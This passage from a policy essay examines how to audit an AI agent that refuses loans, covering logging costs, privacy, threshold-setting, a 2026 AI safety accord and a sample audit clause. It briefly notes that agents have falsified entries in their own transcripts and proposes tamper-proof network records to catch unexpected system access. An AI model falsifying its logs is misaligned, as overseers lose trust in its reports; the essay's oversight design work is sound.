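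The best evidence for the third premise comes from nursing homes. According to Philip Howard's account, retold in a Star Tribune book review, Australian homes improved measurably after the country replaced hundreds of detailed rules, such as at least 80 square feet of floor per resident, with broad principles such as a "homelike environment". *The Politics of Legalism*, a 1995 study of nursing-home regulation by Braithwaite and Braithwaite, found that inspectors don't necessarily enforce precise rules more consistently than vague ones. One cause is what the study calls a reliability paradox, in which making part of the law more consistent can make the whole less consistent.

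This could also happen with AI. If a logging rule has 200 items and each inspector has time to check only 20, two inspectors who choose at random will have two items in common on average. They could agree about both and still reach opposite verdicts on the bank.

This is a strong argument against long lists but a weaker one against exactness. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is separately from when it gets its content. Eighty square feet is a rule about means. A rule that 87 out of 100 readers must spot a wrong debt in a letter is just as exact, but it concerns a result and lets the bank choose how to achieve it. Open terms such as "appropriately understandable" also invite minimal compliance.

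Nursing homes also differ from AI systems in that an inspector can walk into a bedroom and judge whether it feels like a home. An automated decision is over in seconds and leaves nothing to inspect unless the system recorded it.

The fifth premise depends on who the assessor is. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, six AI companies are to have outsiders assess their safety controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the objection is right. A standard that has an open term and doesn't define the assessor settles neither what the term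 means nor who is qualified to apply it.

Requirements should therefore be exact where the evidence would otherwise be lost, such as log entries, screen contents and version numbers. They can stay open where the evidence will still exist at the time of the assessment. For example, a requirement that the bank's lending policy be sensible can stay open, because the assessor can read the policy and argue about it.

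### What fuller records cost

ISO/IEC's draft acknowledges that logging adds complexity and cost, can slow a system and increases its footprint. For the bank, storage is a small part of this burden. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 applications a year and makes ten log entries for each. The prices and text sizes below are assumptions, and the other figures come from the tamper-evident log and the replay specification described earlier.

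| Record | Size for one year of applications | Cost of keeping it for ten years at €20 per terabyte a month |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed log entries of 512 bytes | About 0.5 gigabytes | About €1 |
| Credit files, prompts and replies, at 100 kilobytes per application | 10 gigabytes | €24 |
| The model's probabilities for one 500-token answer per application | 10 terabytes | €24,000 |

Only the last row costs enough to debate, and it still comes to just 24 cents per application. Reading the logs costs far more than storing them. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing to search about 1,300 agent transcripts, or roughly $300 per transcript. Loan logs are much shorter, but one hour of an analyst's work would still cost more than ten years of storage for everything in the first two rows.

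The risk to privacy grows with the retention period. The bank holds about 50,000 applicants' files at any time if it keeps records for six months, and a million if it keeps them for ten years. A single break-in could expose them all. A rule that sets only a minimum period, like the one the automated tool checks, never penalises a company for keeping too much. The bank can reduce the exposure by deleting whatever the agent retrieved but didn't use, but the auditor then has to trust that the agent didn't use it.

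The risk to trade secrets is harder to quantify. The software company may not want competitors to see its scoring formula, and a model's full probabilities could help somebody copy the model. Neither is a good reason to avoid recording, because the company can keep the material and show it only to an auditor bound to secrecy, or to an authority or court, as the Court of Justice allows when a company explains an automated decision. The ISO/IEC draft requires providers to justify certain limits on logging, but trade secrets aren't among them. Adding them would be worthwhile because outsiders find this excuse the hardest to check.

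### Who could set the thresholds

Someone has to set the maximum number of errors and the minimum length of time. The European drafts leave this largely to the provider, which knows the system best but also gains most from lenient thresholds. Standards committees have less incentive to be lenient, but they are slow. Courts can set a threshold only after harm has occurred. Large banks can write thresholds into their contracts immediately, but small lenders have to accept the supplier's terms.

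A financial regulator is probably the best choice for credit scoring, since it already inspects many banks and can learn what a good record looks like by comparing them. It would need technical staff, because the choice between rules and broad goals affects the expertise a regulator needs, according to a paper published by the UK government.

The large American AI companies are about to set their own thresholds. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. In early December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have what the White House called "minimum internal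 standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

"Internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards. These standards could still converge, because the companies have also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices. However, the auditors are due a month before the criteria they would apply. If they help to write the criteria, they will later judge their own work, and Desai warns against this kind of conflict.

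One of the controls is meant to ensure that models don't access technical systems in "unexpected ways". An auditor can't apply this until the company has listed the systems each job is expected to access. The auditor can then check a record of the job's connections for any system that isn't on the list. That record should come from network equipment that the model can't alter, since agents have already falsified entries in their own transcripts. These standards won't cover loan refusals, but one of the six companies might well supply the language model inside the bank's agent.

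### A sample clause

The bank doesn't have to wait for anyone. It could put this clause in its contract with the software company:

1. Record. For every application, the bank keeps the following under one case number: each credit file that the agent retrieved, with its owner's name; each fact that the language model passed to the scoring tool, with the file it came from; the score, the cut-off and the version of each component; and the name of the clerk who signed, what the screen showed and how long it was open. The software company supplies anything that only it or its suppliers hold. Every evening the bank sends the regulator a hash of the day's records.
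2. Reader. The readers are credit analysts with at least three years' experience who have never worked for the bank or the software company.
3. Task. From the record alone and within 30 minutes, the reader states whose files the agent used, which facts came from somebody else's file, whether the score was below the cut-off in force and who signed.
4. Sample. Once a year, an independent auditor draws 100 refusals at random from the bank's letters. The auditor also submits 100 test applications designed to make the agent retrieve a second person's file. The readers receive all 200 records in random order.
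5. Pass mark. Every one of the 100 letters has a record. In each group, readers answer all the questions correctly for at least 96 records.
6. Retention. The bank keeps each record for three years after the decision, or until it has settled any complaint, whichever is later. It then deletes the record.

The auditor takes the true answers from the credit agency's list of requests, the lending policy and the bank's register of staff. The auditor needs the test applications because mixed-up files are rare. A sample of 100 ordinary refusals might contain none, and a reader who always answered "only hers" would then get a perfect score on the first two questions.

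If readers could use only 90% of the records, a group would reach 96 about 2% of the time. If they could use 98%, a group would reach it about 95% of the time, and both groups would pass about 90% of the time. The reading takes at most 100 hours a year.

The clause has several weaknesses. The pass mark allows a fair number of failures. If the bank refuses 50,000 people a year and 98% of the records are usable, 1,000 people have an unusable record. The readers also see only the facts that the model passed on. If it overlooked the applicant's second income, none of the four questions would reveal this, so the task needs a fifth question about what the model left out. No question depends on the record of the clerk's screen, so the bank could fill that field with meaningless data and still pass.

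The test applications require the credit agency to agree to put invented people in its database. The software company might learn to recognise these applications and log them more carefully than real ones. The random sample includes only refusals, so it would miss any applicant who got a loan based on somebody else's file.

Several of the numbers are guesses. A trial with a dozen analysts could replace the 30-minute figure with a better-founded one. The three-year period should follow the local deadline for bringing a claim, which differs between countries. The same requirements apply to loans of €500 and €50,000, and a regulator might reasonably want lighter ones for small loans.

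The stranger has the best complaint. They never applied for anything, yet the bank would keep their credit file for three years because of its own mistake. The clause should require the bank to tell the stranger and to keep only the file entries that the model passed to the scoring tool.
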